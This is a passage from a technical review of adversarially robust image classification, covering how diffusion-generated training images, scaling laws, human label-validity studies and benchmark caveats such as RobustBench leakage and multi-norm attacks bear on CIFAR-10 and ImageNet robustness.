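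In the Gaussian model, suppose n₀ labelled examples are just enough for an ordinary error of at most one third. Carmon and colleagues proved that the robust error falls to 0.1% or less with this many additional unlabelled inputs:

$$\tilde n\ \ge\ 288\,n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

The corresponding bound for labelled examples has a 4 in place of the 288. In these bounds, matching labelled examples takes up to 72 times as many unlabelled inputs, and this factor does not depend on the dimension of the data.

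Wrong pseudo-labels do limited harm because they cancel only part of the contribution from the correct ones. If two thirds of the pseudo-labels are right, multiplying each input by its pseudo-label and averaging gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the class mean, plus noise that shrinks as more inputs are added. This average points in the same direction as the class mean, and a linear classifier's decisions depend only on direction. If only some of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, the method still works but needs more unlabelled inputs.

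On SVHN, a network trained on 73,000 labelled images kept 75.3% accuracy under a PGD attack of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%. Using their true labels instead raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the extra images rather than from their true labels.

On CIFAR-10, half a million pseudo-labelled photographs from a large web collection gave 62.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without them. As few as 8,000 of the original labels were enough to beat a network trained only on the 50,000 labelled photographs. But the final training has to be adversarial. Ordinary training on the same half million photographs gave 96.4% clean accuracy and zero accuracy under attack.

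Other researchers reached the same conclusion independently. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones on CIFAR-10. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proved that, in a Gaussian mixture, enough unlabelled data make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning.

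Unlike generated images, these extra inputs were all new draws from the real distribution. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to any procedure that starts from n examples, including training a generator, sampling from it and training a classifier on the samples. In the Gaussian model, a generator could estimate the class mean from 25 examples and produce a million points around its estimate. The average of those points would be almost exactly the same estimate, including its error, so the classifier would gain nothing.

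According to the theory, therefore, generated images can help only if adversarial training makes poor use of the photographs it already has, and robust overfitting suggests that it does. A diffusion model's design may also suit images well, so that it interpolates between photographs better than a classifier would by itself.

### When are generated images good enough?

Gowal and colleagues asked what would make training on generated images as good as training on unlimited real ones. They listed four conditions:

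1. The classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels is right on every realistic image.
2. Generated images have the same distribution as real ones.
3. The generator never produces an image that is adversarial to the labelling classifier.
4. Every kind of realistic image has some chance of being generated.

If the generated images have correct labels and the same distribution as real images, training on them is the same problem as training on real images and has the same solution. If the classifier is large enough to fit anything, the distributions can differ, as long as the generated images are accurately labeled, include no adversarial images and cover every realistic case. Such a classifier can reduce its adversarial loss on the generated images to zero, and it then makes no adversarial errors on real images either, because the generated images cover them.

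Both results assume an unlimited supply of generated images, and neither explains how a generator trained on 50,000 photographs could meet the conditions. Their practical use is to suggest what to look for in a generator. A small classifier needs realistic images because fitting unrealistic ones would use up its limited capacity, while a large classifier mainly needs coverage.

Gowal and colleagues tested this idea with the blurry samples that added 0.93 points of robust accuracy. For each class, they compressed the 5,000 photographs to 200 numbers each using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most. They then fitted a normal distribution to these numbers, drew 100,000 new sets of 200 from it and turned them back into images. The blurry images helped as long as they made up no more than half of each batch, and helped most at 20%.

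They took this as evidence that random images can be enough when they cover the real ones. However, the blurry images do not strictly meet the coverage condition. Images rebuilt from 200 numbers occupy a thin slice of a 3,072-dimensional space, and almost every real photograph lies outside that slice. The experiment shows that varied but unrealistic images can help a little, but it does not confirm the theorem.

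In other experiments, the conditions were deliberately violated. In one, the labelling classifier had a clean accuracy of only 74.47% instead of 95.68%. A WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images and these worse labels still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with the better labels and 54.44% without generated images, so more than half of the gain remained.

To vary coverage, the researchers treated images from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, as real data. The training images were 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images, drawn from between zero and ten of the classes. Robust accuracy rose as more classes appeared, especially for large networks. With all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 beat a ResNet-18 by 17.37 points. The larger network also gained more on ImageNet, where five million generated images raised a ResNet-50 only from 42.57% to 42.75% and helped a ResNet-152 slightly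 more.

### Nearest neighbours

Gowal and colleagues compared generators by taking 10,000 images from each and finding every image's nearest neighbour in the feature space of the Inception network. The neighbour could be one of 10,000 training photographs, one of 10,000 test photographs or another image from the same generator. If generated images were as good as new photographs, each group would supply about a third of the neighbours. For each generator, the last column gives the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with a million of its images.

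| Source of images | Nearest to training set | Nearest to test set | Nearest to each other | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 7.71 | – |
| Gaussian blurs | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
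| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Mixup images have a better FID than BigGAN images, but nine in ten are closest to a training image. Fewer CutMix images (60.30%) are closest to the training set, and 7.40% are closest to the test set. DDPM images are the most evenly split and give the most robustness.

Gowal and colleagues suspected that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised its training set, which might explain why its images improve robustness less than DDPM's despite their better FID. StyleGAN2 images are closest to the training set slightly more often than to the test set, but the difference is only 91 images in 10,000 and could easily be chance. StyleGAN2 images are also more often closest to one another, which is a clearer difference and suggests less variety.

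The method also uses only 10,000 of the 50,000 photographs that the generators learned from, so a copy of one of the other 40,000 would not count as close to the training set. The results also depend on which network supplies the features. With features from a different network, designed to measure visual similarity, 31.20% of DDPM images were closest to the training set and 26.39% to the test set, a much less even split than with Inception's features.

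Results from training on generated images alone are stronger evidence that variety matters. A WRN-28-10 trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy on real test photographs, about six points less than on new DDPM images. One trained only on BigGAN images reached 43.34% on real photographs but about 95% on new BigGAN images. Gowal and colleagues suggest that BigGAN images are easy to classify because they vary so little. A network can learn to resist almost all attacks on such images without learning much about photographs.

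### Guarantees based on distance

A classifier that is robust on generated images should also be robust on real ones if the two kinds are similar enough. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* turns this into a bound. It measures a classifier's average robustness R by the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. For real data D and generated data D̃,

$$\big|R(h,D)-R(h,\tilde D)\big|\ \le\ W(D,\tilde D)$$

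where h is the classifier and W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. To calculate W, one pairs generated images with real images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The bound follows because moving an image by some distance can change its distance from the nearest error by at most that amount. If W is 0.2, average robustness on the two kinds of data differs by at most 0.2.

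The researchers checked the bound on ten classes of artificial data, each with a normal distribution in 128 dimensions. They trained a small network robustly on these data, then shifted the means and covariances of the classes and measured its robustness again. The change in robustness always stayed below the bound.

For photographs the bound is probably too loose to be useful. If a generated image of a frog differs from its real counterpart by 20 steps in every colour value, the distance between them is about 4.3, nearly nine times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The bound also applies to an already trained classifier, so it limits how much robustness is lost between generated and real images but does not show that generated images improve a classifier trained on real ones.

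Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, studied ordinary binary classifiers trained only on synthetic data. They assume that an image has the same label probabilities whether it is real or synthetic. If synthetic images occur everywhere real ones do, and are not too much rarer there, the error on real images falls at the usual rate as the synthetic training set grows. If synthetic images miss some region entirely, a flexible classifier can be almost perfect on the synthetic data and as wrong as possible on real images in that region. This can happen even when the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic distributions is tiny.

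They demonstrated the failure with 32,200 images that four modern generators had made as counterparts to ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. They trained a network on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones, which gave an error of at most 0.5% on synthetic images and up to 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training does not produce such networks. Across 90 networks trained only on synthetic images, those with lower error on synthetic images usually had lower error on real ones too.

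Odunlami and colleagues' theory bounds only the error on unaltered images, not adversarial loss. By an "adversarial classifier" they mean the worst possible classifier, not one under attack. Their generators were also trained on data outside the classifier's training set, so the experiments do not address why reusing the same 50,000 photographs would help.

One of their results does suggest a link with robustness. The guarantee holds again if the classifier's output and the true label probabilities change slowly enough between nearby images, because a real image close enough to a correctly classified synthetic one must then get the right label. Adversarial training pushes a network towards this kind of stability, but only within the perturbation budget, and few photographs are likely to lie within 8/255 of a generated image in every colour value.

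### Should generated classes be easier to tell apart?

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* that the best synthetic images are distributed differently from real ones. They return to the two Gaussian classes, with real means μ and −μ, and let the synthetic classes have different means, μ̃ and −μ̃. A classifier trained on the real examples assigns pseudo-labels to the synthetic ones, and the final linear classifier is trained on both sets.

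With enough synthetic data, clean error is lowest when μ̃ is a positive multiple of μ. Robust error is lowest when

$$\tilde\mu=c\,(\mu-\varepsilon\mathbf 1)$$

for some c > 0, where **1** is a vector of ones. Suppose there are only two coordinates, with means 1 and 0.3, and ε is 0.25. For clean accuracy, the synthetic means should be in the ratio 1 to 0.3. For robust accuracy the ratio is 0.75 to 0.05, so the second coordinate hardly counts. This makes sense because an attacker can wipe out most of the difference between the classes in that coordinate.

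In both cases, a larger c lowers the error because it moves the synthetic classes further apart without changing their spread. The pseudo-labels are then more often right, and each example gives a clearer signal. Ouyang and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss to the diffusion sampler to steer the generated images towards more distinguishable features. They wanted more robustness from fewer images, since by their account generating the 100 million used by Gowal and colleagues takes more than 99 GPU-days. They report good results on simulated data and image datasets.

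The formula is consistent with the conditions of Gowal and colleagues, which are sufficient but not necessary. It does not explain why images made from the same training set would help, because the best synthetic distribution depends on μ, and a generator can only estimate μ from the training data. The BigGAN results suggest a further limit, since the classes in those images were very easy to tell apart, yet the images added little robustness. In the Gaussian model, the classes move further apart while the variety within each class stays the same, but a real generator may make its classes easier to distinguish by producing less varied images.

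### Learning from the diffusion model's features

Huang and colleagues tested whether a diffusion model has something to teach a classifier apart from its images. To remove noise from a picture, the model computes internal features that describe what the picture contains. Their method, diffusion representation alignment, trains the classifier to produce similar features when it is under attack:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{AT}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h(\hat x)),\,h_{\mathrm{diff}}(x_t)\big)$$

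L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, and h(x̂) is the classifier's features for the attacked image x̂. The frozen diffusion model takes a clean copy of the image with a little random noise added and produces the features h_diff(x_t). A small extra network g maps between the two sets of features, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The weight λ is 1.2. The classifier doesn't use the diffusion model at inference, so it runs no slower.

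The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 51.77% |
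| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 56.42% |

In the first row, the diffusion model and the classifier were trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, and the classifier was trained on no generated images. The diffusion model's features still raised the classifier's robust accuracy by 2.44 points and its clean accuracy by 4.56, so the diffusion model had evidently learned something from the photographs that adversarial training had missed. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was smaller when the classifier was also trained on generated images, which suggests that the benefits of the features and the images partly overlap. However, the networks and training times differ between rows, and for ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet the benefit hardly shrank.

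Learning to generate images seems to produce more useful features than learning to classify noisy ones, at least for the one classifier Huang and colleagues tested. Diffusion models train on noisy images. To test whether this alone explains the benefit of their features, Huang and colleagues took the part of the diffusion network that supplies the features and trained it to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise. With a million generated images, aligning a classifier with this network gave 62.62% robust accuracy, compared with 64.09% with diffusion features and 63.35% with no alignment.

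The diffusion features are not robust enough to replace adversarial training. A simple classifier built on them resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but much less well than an adversarially trained one. Adversarially training the diffusion network itself as a classifier gave 55.76%, about two points less than aligning a separate classifier with it.

### Is image quality the main cause?

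Huang and colleagues also studied how generated images change a classifier's features. They ranked the directions in which the features vary, from most to least variation, and counted how many a CIFAR-10 network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Adding generated images to the training photographs reduced the number from 14 to 11. This suggests that generated images concentrate the information used for classification in fewer dimensions.

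The effect is small and applies only to clean accuracy. The number of directions that gave the highest accuracy under attack rose from 9 to 11. Alignment with diffusion features had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, raising the number for clean accuracy from 14 to 42 in networks trained only on photographs. Both methods make classifiers more robust, so using fewer dimensions cannot explain robustness in general.

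They suggest that generated images have this effect because, as earlier work had found, they are easier to classify than real ones. They therefore conjecture more broadly that image quality, which earlier papers had mostly credited, might not be the most important reason generated data help. The conjecture fits the results for Gaussian blurs and StyleGAN2.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with different numbers of sampling steps gives only partial support. The poor images generated with five steps still gave a little over a third of the benefit of the best ones, but the rest depended on better images.

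FID cannot separate the effects of realism and variety because it depends on both. The five-step images may have been less varied as well as less realistic, and Huang and colleagues ran no experiment that changed only one of the two. The comparisons between generators suggest that variety matters a great deal but do not rule out a large role for realism.

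## How far can the gains go, and can the scores be trusted?

Better images, more images and larger networks all make classifiers more robust, but most experiments changed only one at a time. Bartoldson and colleagues varied all three in more than 230 CIFAR-10 training runs and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's robustness from its size and training data. It suggests that robust accuracy at the standard attack budget of 8/255 will level off near 90%. They then asked people to classify attacked images and found that some attacks change what the picture shows, so even a perfect classifier would not score 100%.

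### The scaling law

The study used seven sources of generated images. Five came from EDM, the diffusion model in the DM-AT recipe, run with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 sampling steps, which gave FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.82. The sixth was PFGM++, a physics-inspired relative of diffusion models, with an FID of 1.76. The seventh used discriminator guidance, in which a second network helps steer samples towards realistic images, and had an FID of 1.65.

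Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million images from one source at a time. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once, so more images also meant longer training. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of more images from the effect of longer training.

They measured each network's TRADES loss on attacked test images. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, their fitted formula is

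$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, which falls by about 15% when the number of weights doubles. The second is the loss due to limited data, which also falls by about 15% when the number of images doubles. The third is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images from the same generator. It falls from 0.74 at an FID of 14.26 to 0.56 at an FID of 1.65, and would be 0.48 at an FID of zero.

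Better images make the second term larger because a network gains more from adding good images than poor ones, so more of its loss depends on how many images it has. Better images also lower the third term, and when the dataset is large, this drop outweighs the increase in the second.

A straight line converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

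This accuracy is usually about a percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The table applies both formulas to the largest network in the study, which has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, and then removes one limit at a time.

| Case | Size term | Data term | Remaining loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network, FID 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% |
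| Same network and number of images, FID 0 | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.480 | 78.0% |
| Unlimited network and images, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited network and images, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

About four fifths of the largest network's loss comes from the third term, which neither a bigger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce. Scaling up with today's generators could therefore add about ten points at most, and the gains would come slowly. According to the formula, ten times as much computation would add roughly 2.4 points, and another tenfold increase would add 1.8.

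The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' record DM-AT network was too large for the number of images it trained on. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

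Their largest network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. It trained on 500 million images, with one photograph for every seven generated images. The generated images came from a set of 300 million, so some were repeated. Another network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so the classifier doesn't need the photographs once a good generator has learned from them.

### Testing the extrapolation

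The formula works well near the data used to fit it. It accurately predicted the loss for PFGM++ and six-step EDM, two sources that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. For the largest network, it predicts 73.6% accuracy under PGD, about a point less than the network's AutoAttack score implies. The photographs in that network's training set may explain the difference.

The 90% plateau is much less certain because it lies far outside the range of the experiments. The formula contains a constant term, so the fit would produce some plateau even if robust accuracy could keep rising. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no constant term, and a third formula that treats image quality differently. They compared the three formulas' predictions for a training run on PFGM++ images that uses 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 7,000 times as many as their largest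 run. The power law predicts a loss of 0.50 (about 88% accuracy), the main formula 0.61 (about 80%) and the third formula 0.63 (about 79%).

Bartoldson and colleagues say the three approaches lead to similar conclusions, and all three do imply that Wang and colleagues' network was too large. But the predictions differ by more than the 7.6 points gained since Gowal and colleagues set the 2021 record for networks trained without extra photographs. The third formula also predicts a plateau of about 87% instead of 90%.

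Bartoldson and colleagues treat an FID of zero as equivalent to an unlimited supply of real CIFAR-10 images, but a generator that merely copied its 50,000 training photographs would also score close to zero. FID also failed to predict that DDPM images would add more robustness than StyleGAN2 images. It probably predicts robustness better in their study because five of the seven image sources are the same model run for different numbers of steps.

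Later results neither confirm nor refute the plateau. The largest network still led RobustBench in April 2026, which fits the prediction that further gains require a lot of compute. But few research groups can afford to train at this scale, so the lack of a higher score is weak evidence of a plateau. The formula also covers only wide residual networks trained in one way, so it does not apply to Huang and colleagues' result, which reached 72.03% with 50 million generated images by using a vision transformer and a diffusion model's internal features.

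Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. For that much computation and an FID of zero, their formula gives an optimal network of nearly three trillion weights, trained on 45 trillion images. It predicts an accuracy of 88.7%, slightly below their estimate for people. The 10³⁰ figure is therefore only rough, and changing the formula could shift it by many orders of magnitude. But it supports their argument that progress will need better methods as well as more computation.

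### When an attacked image no longer matches its label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the plateau was partly due to the benchmark. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Working at their own pace, three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

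On average, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The researchers note that this is close to the plateau in their formula.

The attack caused only some of the human errors. Average accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on the originals, which implies that the same people got between 11% and 15% of the originals wrong. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The network probably fails on a large share of these hard images.

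The researchers therefore used a stricter test to decide which images no longer fit their labels. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants, including GPT-4, labelled it correctly, or if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. The widely quoted figure of about 10% is the average human error rate, not the share of invalid images.

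In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In one example, the attack made a photograph of a horse look like a dog. The remaining invalid images were too unclear to show any particular object. Earlier research found that attacks on robust networks are especially likely to fool people. A robust network ignores faint, noise-like changes, so an attack has to alter features that people also use.

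This undermines an assumption behind robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues chose RobustBench's budgets to be small enough that the true label would stay the same. If a change of 8/255 can turn a picture of a horse into one of a dog, a classifier that correctly answers "dog" is marked wrong. To score 100%, it would have to give such pictures their original labels.

Without the invalid images, the best network scores 79.49% instead of 73.71%, and the estimated human score rises to 96.46%. The network is still about 17 points behind people. This correction is hard to add to the leaderboard because AutoAttack produces different images for each network. Weaker networks probably fail on more images that people can still recognise, so adjusting every score by the same amount would be wrong.

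The human study is too small to set a firm limit. All three participants knew CIFAR-10 and belonged to the team that proposed the explanation, and different rules for validity would give different counts. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% is an upper estimate of human accuracy against an attack designed to fool people. When the researchers applied the ten-step PGD attack used in training to one test image, the image came to look partly like another class, so adversarial training may teach some wrong labels.

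A robust accuracy close to the human score would not mean that a network sees as people do. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted images of random noise until a network assigned them to a class with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with only about 10 for natural images of one class.

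Across 18 networks, greater robustness went with fewer directions, but even the most robust networks remained far from the figure for natural photographs. They confidently recognised objects in vast numbers of pictures that mean nothing to people. AutoAttack does not test for this because it makes only small changes to real photographs. The measurement may exaggerate the gap, since the networks' pictures begin as noise spread over every direction, whereas the comparison uses photographs. Even so, a network can resist small changes to a photograph and still recognise objects in noise.

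### Do generated images resemble the test set too closely?

Pan, Tang, Li and Yao argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that generated training images may inflate the leaderboard scores. They compared image features and found that generated datasets resemble the CIFAR-10 test images much more closely than the original training set does. The test images with the closest generated counterparts also gained the most robustness. Training on as little as 1% of the generated images, chosen for their similarity to the test set, gave about as much robustness as training on all of them. They call this an "Implicit Information Advantage" because the network in effect trains on near-duplicates of the test images.

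This differs from ordinary test-set leakage because, in the standard recipe, the generator trains only on the training photographs. Some of its images resemble test images because both resemble those photographs. The number of generated images also makes close matches more likely, since a dataset of 50 million images has a thousand times as many chances to contain one as the original 50,000 photographs.

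A good generator should produce images that resemble unseen photographs, and a classifier should do best on test images that its training data cover well. The correlation that Pan and colleagues report would therefore appear whether the scores were inflated or the classifier had generalised well. Gowal and colleagues' comparison of nearest neighbours in Inception's feature space also gives little sign that DDPM images are especially close to the test set.

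The 1% experiment is harder to interpret because choosing images by their similarity to the test set leaks information from that set into training. The interpretation also depends on the size of the full dataset. If it had 50 million images, the 1% subset would have 500,000, and it would be no surprise if that subset did nearly as well. Wang and colleagues got 62.76% robust accuracy with 500,000 images chosen without using the test set, compared with 64.53% with 50 million. If the full dataset had one million images, the subset would have 10,000, and similarity to the test images would have to explain much more of the result.

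*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* tested selecting images by their general realism. The researchers trained a network to tell real images from generated ones and used it to sort six million DDPM images into ten equal groups. They then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs plus one group at a time. Training with the most realistic group gave up to four percentage points more robust accuracy than training with the least realistic. Images close to the real distribution are therefore more useful for training, which could explain part of Pan and colleagues' result without any inflation.

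A new test set could help distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train one network on the 1% of images closest to the CIFAR-10 test set and another on the full dataset, then attack both on new photographs not used in the selection. If the first network matched the second only on the original test set, its score there would be partly due to the selection. If it also matched the second on the new photographs, the selected images would just be good training data.

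The same approach could check the leaderboard scores, for example with CIFAR-10.1, the newer sample of similar photographs that Croce and colleagues used. If resemblance to the original test images inflates scores, networks trained on generated images should lose more accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 than equally robust networks trained without them. Croce and colleagues found that more robust networks generally did better on CIFAR-10.1 too, which is mildly reassuring, but they didn't design that comparison to isolate the effect of generated data.

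The scores could still be inflated in a subtler way. If some CIFAR-10 test photographs are nearly identical to training photographs, the generator will tend to produce more versions of them. Removing these near-duplicates from the test set would show how much they raise the scores.

### Robustness depends on the attack used in training

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks separately for each norm, at a single budget, so a high score may not hold under other attacks. The record DM-AT network that was trained against ℓ∞ attacks scores 15 points lower under ℓ2 attacks than its counterpart trained against ℓ2 attacks. Both networks have the same design and were trained on 50 million generated images, so the difference comes mainly from the attack used in training.

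The difference can be much larger for other kinds of attack. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) reproduces Laidlaw and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. One of the attacks, StAdv, shifts parts of the image slightly instead of changing each colour value within a fixed limit.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
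| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| All three | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% |

The network trained against StAdv has almost no resistance to the other two attacks. Training against all three gives some protection against each, but much less than training against that attack alone. These networks were trained without generated images, so the table does not show whether adding them would help a network resist several attacks at once.

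Even a larger budget in the same norm can defeat much of the protection. *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that the accuracy of a 34-layer wide network trained with TRADES at 8/255 falls from 55.79% at that budget to 23.18% at 16/255. Part of that drop may not reflect a weakness in the network, because many images attacked at the larger budget may no longer fit their labels.

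*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) found the same weakness on larger photographs. Among its 48 adversarially trained models, those trained against ℓ∞ attacks resisted other attacks poorly. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together helped up to a point, but doubling both training budgets from a moderately high level raised the average score against unforeseen attacks only from 50.8 to 50.9, while clean accuracy fell from 76.5% to 68.4%.

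Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, observe that networks trained on generated images still usually fail to resist kinds of attack absent from training. They propose using the diffusion model itself as the classifier. Their method first adjusts an image slightly to make it more probable under the diffusion model. It then adds noise to the image, has the model predict that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error.

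Chen and colleagues report that their diffusion-based classifier reaches 75.67% robust accuracy at 8/255 and beats adversarially trained networks by more than 30 points under unseen attacks. It never trains on any particular attack, which may be why it transfers better. But it is far slower, because it must run the diffusion model at many noise levels to classify one image. Its score comes from attacks adapted to this method, so it isn't directly comparable with RobustBench scores.

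DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean each image before an ordinary network classifies it. Scores for defences of this kind can fall sharply when someone finds a better attack. The table in *AToP* lists DiffPure's accuracy as 70.0% under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, but Chen and colleagues lowered its accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53% by computing the gradients exactly. Scores for conventional adversarially trained networks have fallen much less under repeated testing, though AutoAttack can still miss successful attacks on them.

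Even a reliable score measures robustness only to the attack tested. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, questioned whether RobustBench results carry over to practical applications, where attackers aren't limited to one norm and perturbation budget.

### The cost of generation and training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the program attacks every image before learning from it. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of three forward passes. Theirs takes 27: 20 for ten PGD steps, one for the prediction on the clean image, and six for the TRADES loss and weight update.

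The total number of operations is then about 7,822 times the number of weights times the number of training images. For the largest network, this is about 1.4 × 10²¹. By the same formula, Wang and colleagues' record network took about 2.1 × 10²⁰, so the largest network used nearly seven times as much computation to gain three points of robust accuracy. A smaller network can save computation when it classifies images. Halving the network from its most efficient size and training on more images to compensate adds only about 10% to the training computation.

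These figures leave out the compute used to generate the images. A 20-step EDM sample takes 39 network evaluations, so 100 million samples take 3.9 billion. If the other two generators use about as much compute per step, the 300 million images took roughly 11 billion evaluations. Training the classifier took the equivalent of 13.5 billion forward passes. The diffusion network and the classifier differ in size, so these counts can't be compared directly, but the compute used for generation is clearly not negligible. Other groups can reuse the images instead of generating their own, as Huang and colleagues did with datasets that Wang and colleagues had released.

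The amount of compute required limits what researchers can check. *Robust Principles* (2023) describes the compute needed for the DM-AT recipe as extreme. The paper uses one million generated images for most comparisons and 50 million only on CIFAR-10. Its modified WRN-70-16 scored 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for the original design.

That difference of 0.38 points is about as large as the spread Gowal and colleagues found among ten networks trained in the same way. The test set of 10,000 images also gives a score near 71% a standard error of about 0.45 points, although comparing two networks on the same images reduces the effect. Researchers therefore need to repeat training runs before they can attribute small differences near the top of the leaderboard to a better method.

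### Outside data in pretrained models

A generator can also bring in information from photographs outside the classifier's training set. On TinyImageNet, the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' network was nearly eight points higher when its generator had trained on all of ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet alone. Both versions could be described as using "only generated images" beyond the original dataset, even though one benefited from a much larger collection of photographs.

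The EDM generators behind the main CIFAR-10 results were trained only on CIFAR-10, so their images add no information from outside photographs. When a generator is trained on a large web collection, a network that learns from its images may be learning indirectly from millions of outside photographs. A fair comparison would give the competing method access to the same photographs.

Pretrained classifiers, such as the DINOv3 networks that Huang and colleagues trained further on ImageNet, raise the same issue. RobustBench marks entries that use extra data, but the label is informative only if it also covers the data used to train the generator and any pretrained network.

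## Does it help to train on generated images that fool a classifier?

The DM-AT recipe uses ordinary samples, which the diffusion model generates without regard to the classifier. The training program attacks these images later by changing each colour value by up to 8/255. Some researchers instead use the generator to search for images that the classifier already gets wrong, and train on those. These images can differ from ordinary samples in pose, colour or handwriting, which takes far larger changes than 8/255. Training on them makes a classifier more robust to similar images and sometimes raises its clean accuracy slightly, but there is little evidence that it helps against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks.

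### Searching inside the generator

A generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the latent code, and a class y into an image. The search starts from a random code z₀ and changes it to raise the classifier's loss. The classifier then trains on the resulting image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z_0,y}\Big[\max_{z\in Z(z_0)}L\big(f_\theta(G(z,y)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, except that the attacker changes the latent code instead of the pixels. Z(z₀) is the set of codes that the search may use, usually those close to z₀. In ordinary adversarial training, the small limit on pixel changes is supposed to keep the label correct. This formula doesn't ensure that the image still shows class y, so the method relies on the generator for that.

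With a diffusion model, the program can change the starting noise, the input that describes the class, or the denoising steps themselves. To steer the steps, it adds the gradient of the classifier's loss to the score:

$$s=\nabla_x\log p_t(x\mid y)+w\,\nabla_x L\big(f(\hat x_0),\,y\big)$$

Here x̂₀ is the denoised estimate of the image. The first term moves the image towards class y, and the second moves it towards images that the classifier mislabels. For example, if each image were a single number, with frogs near 2 and trucks near −2, a small weight w would give unusual frogs, while a large one could give trucks labelled "frog".

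### Methods that only produce attacks

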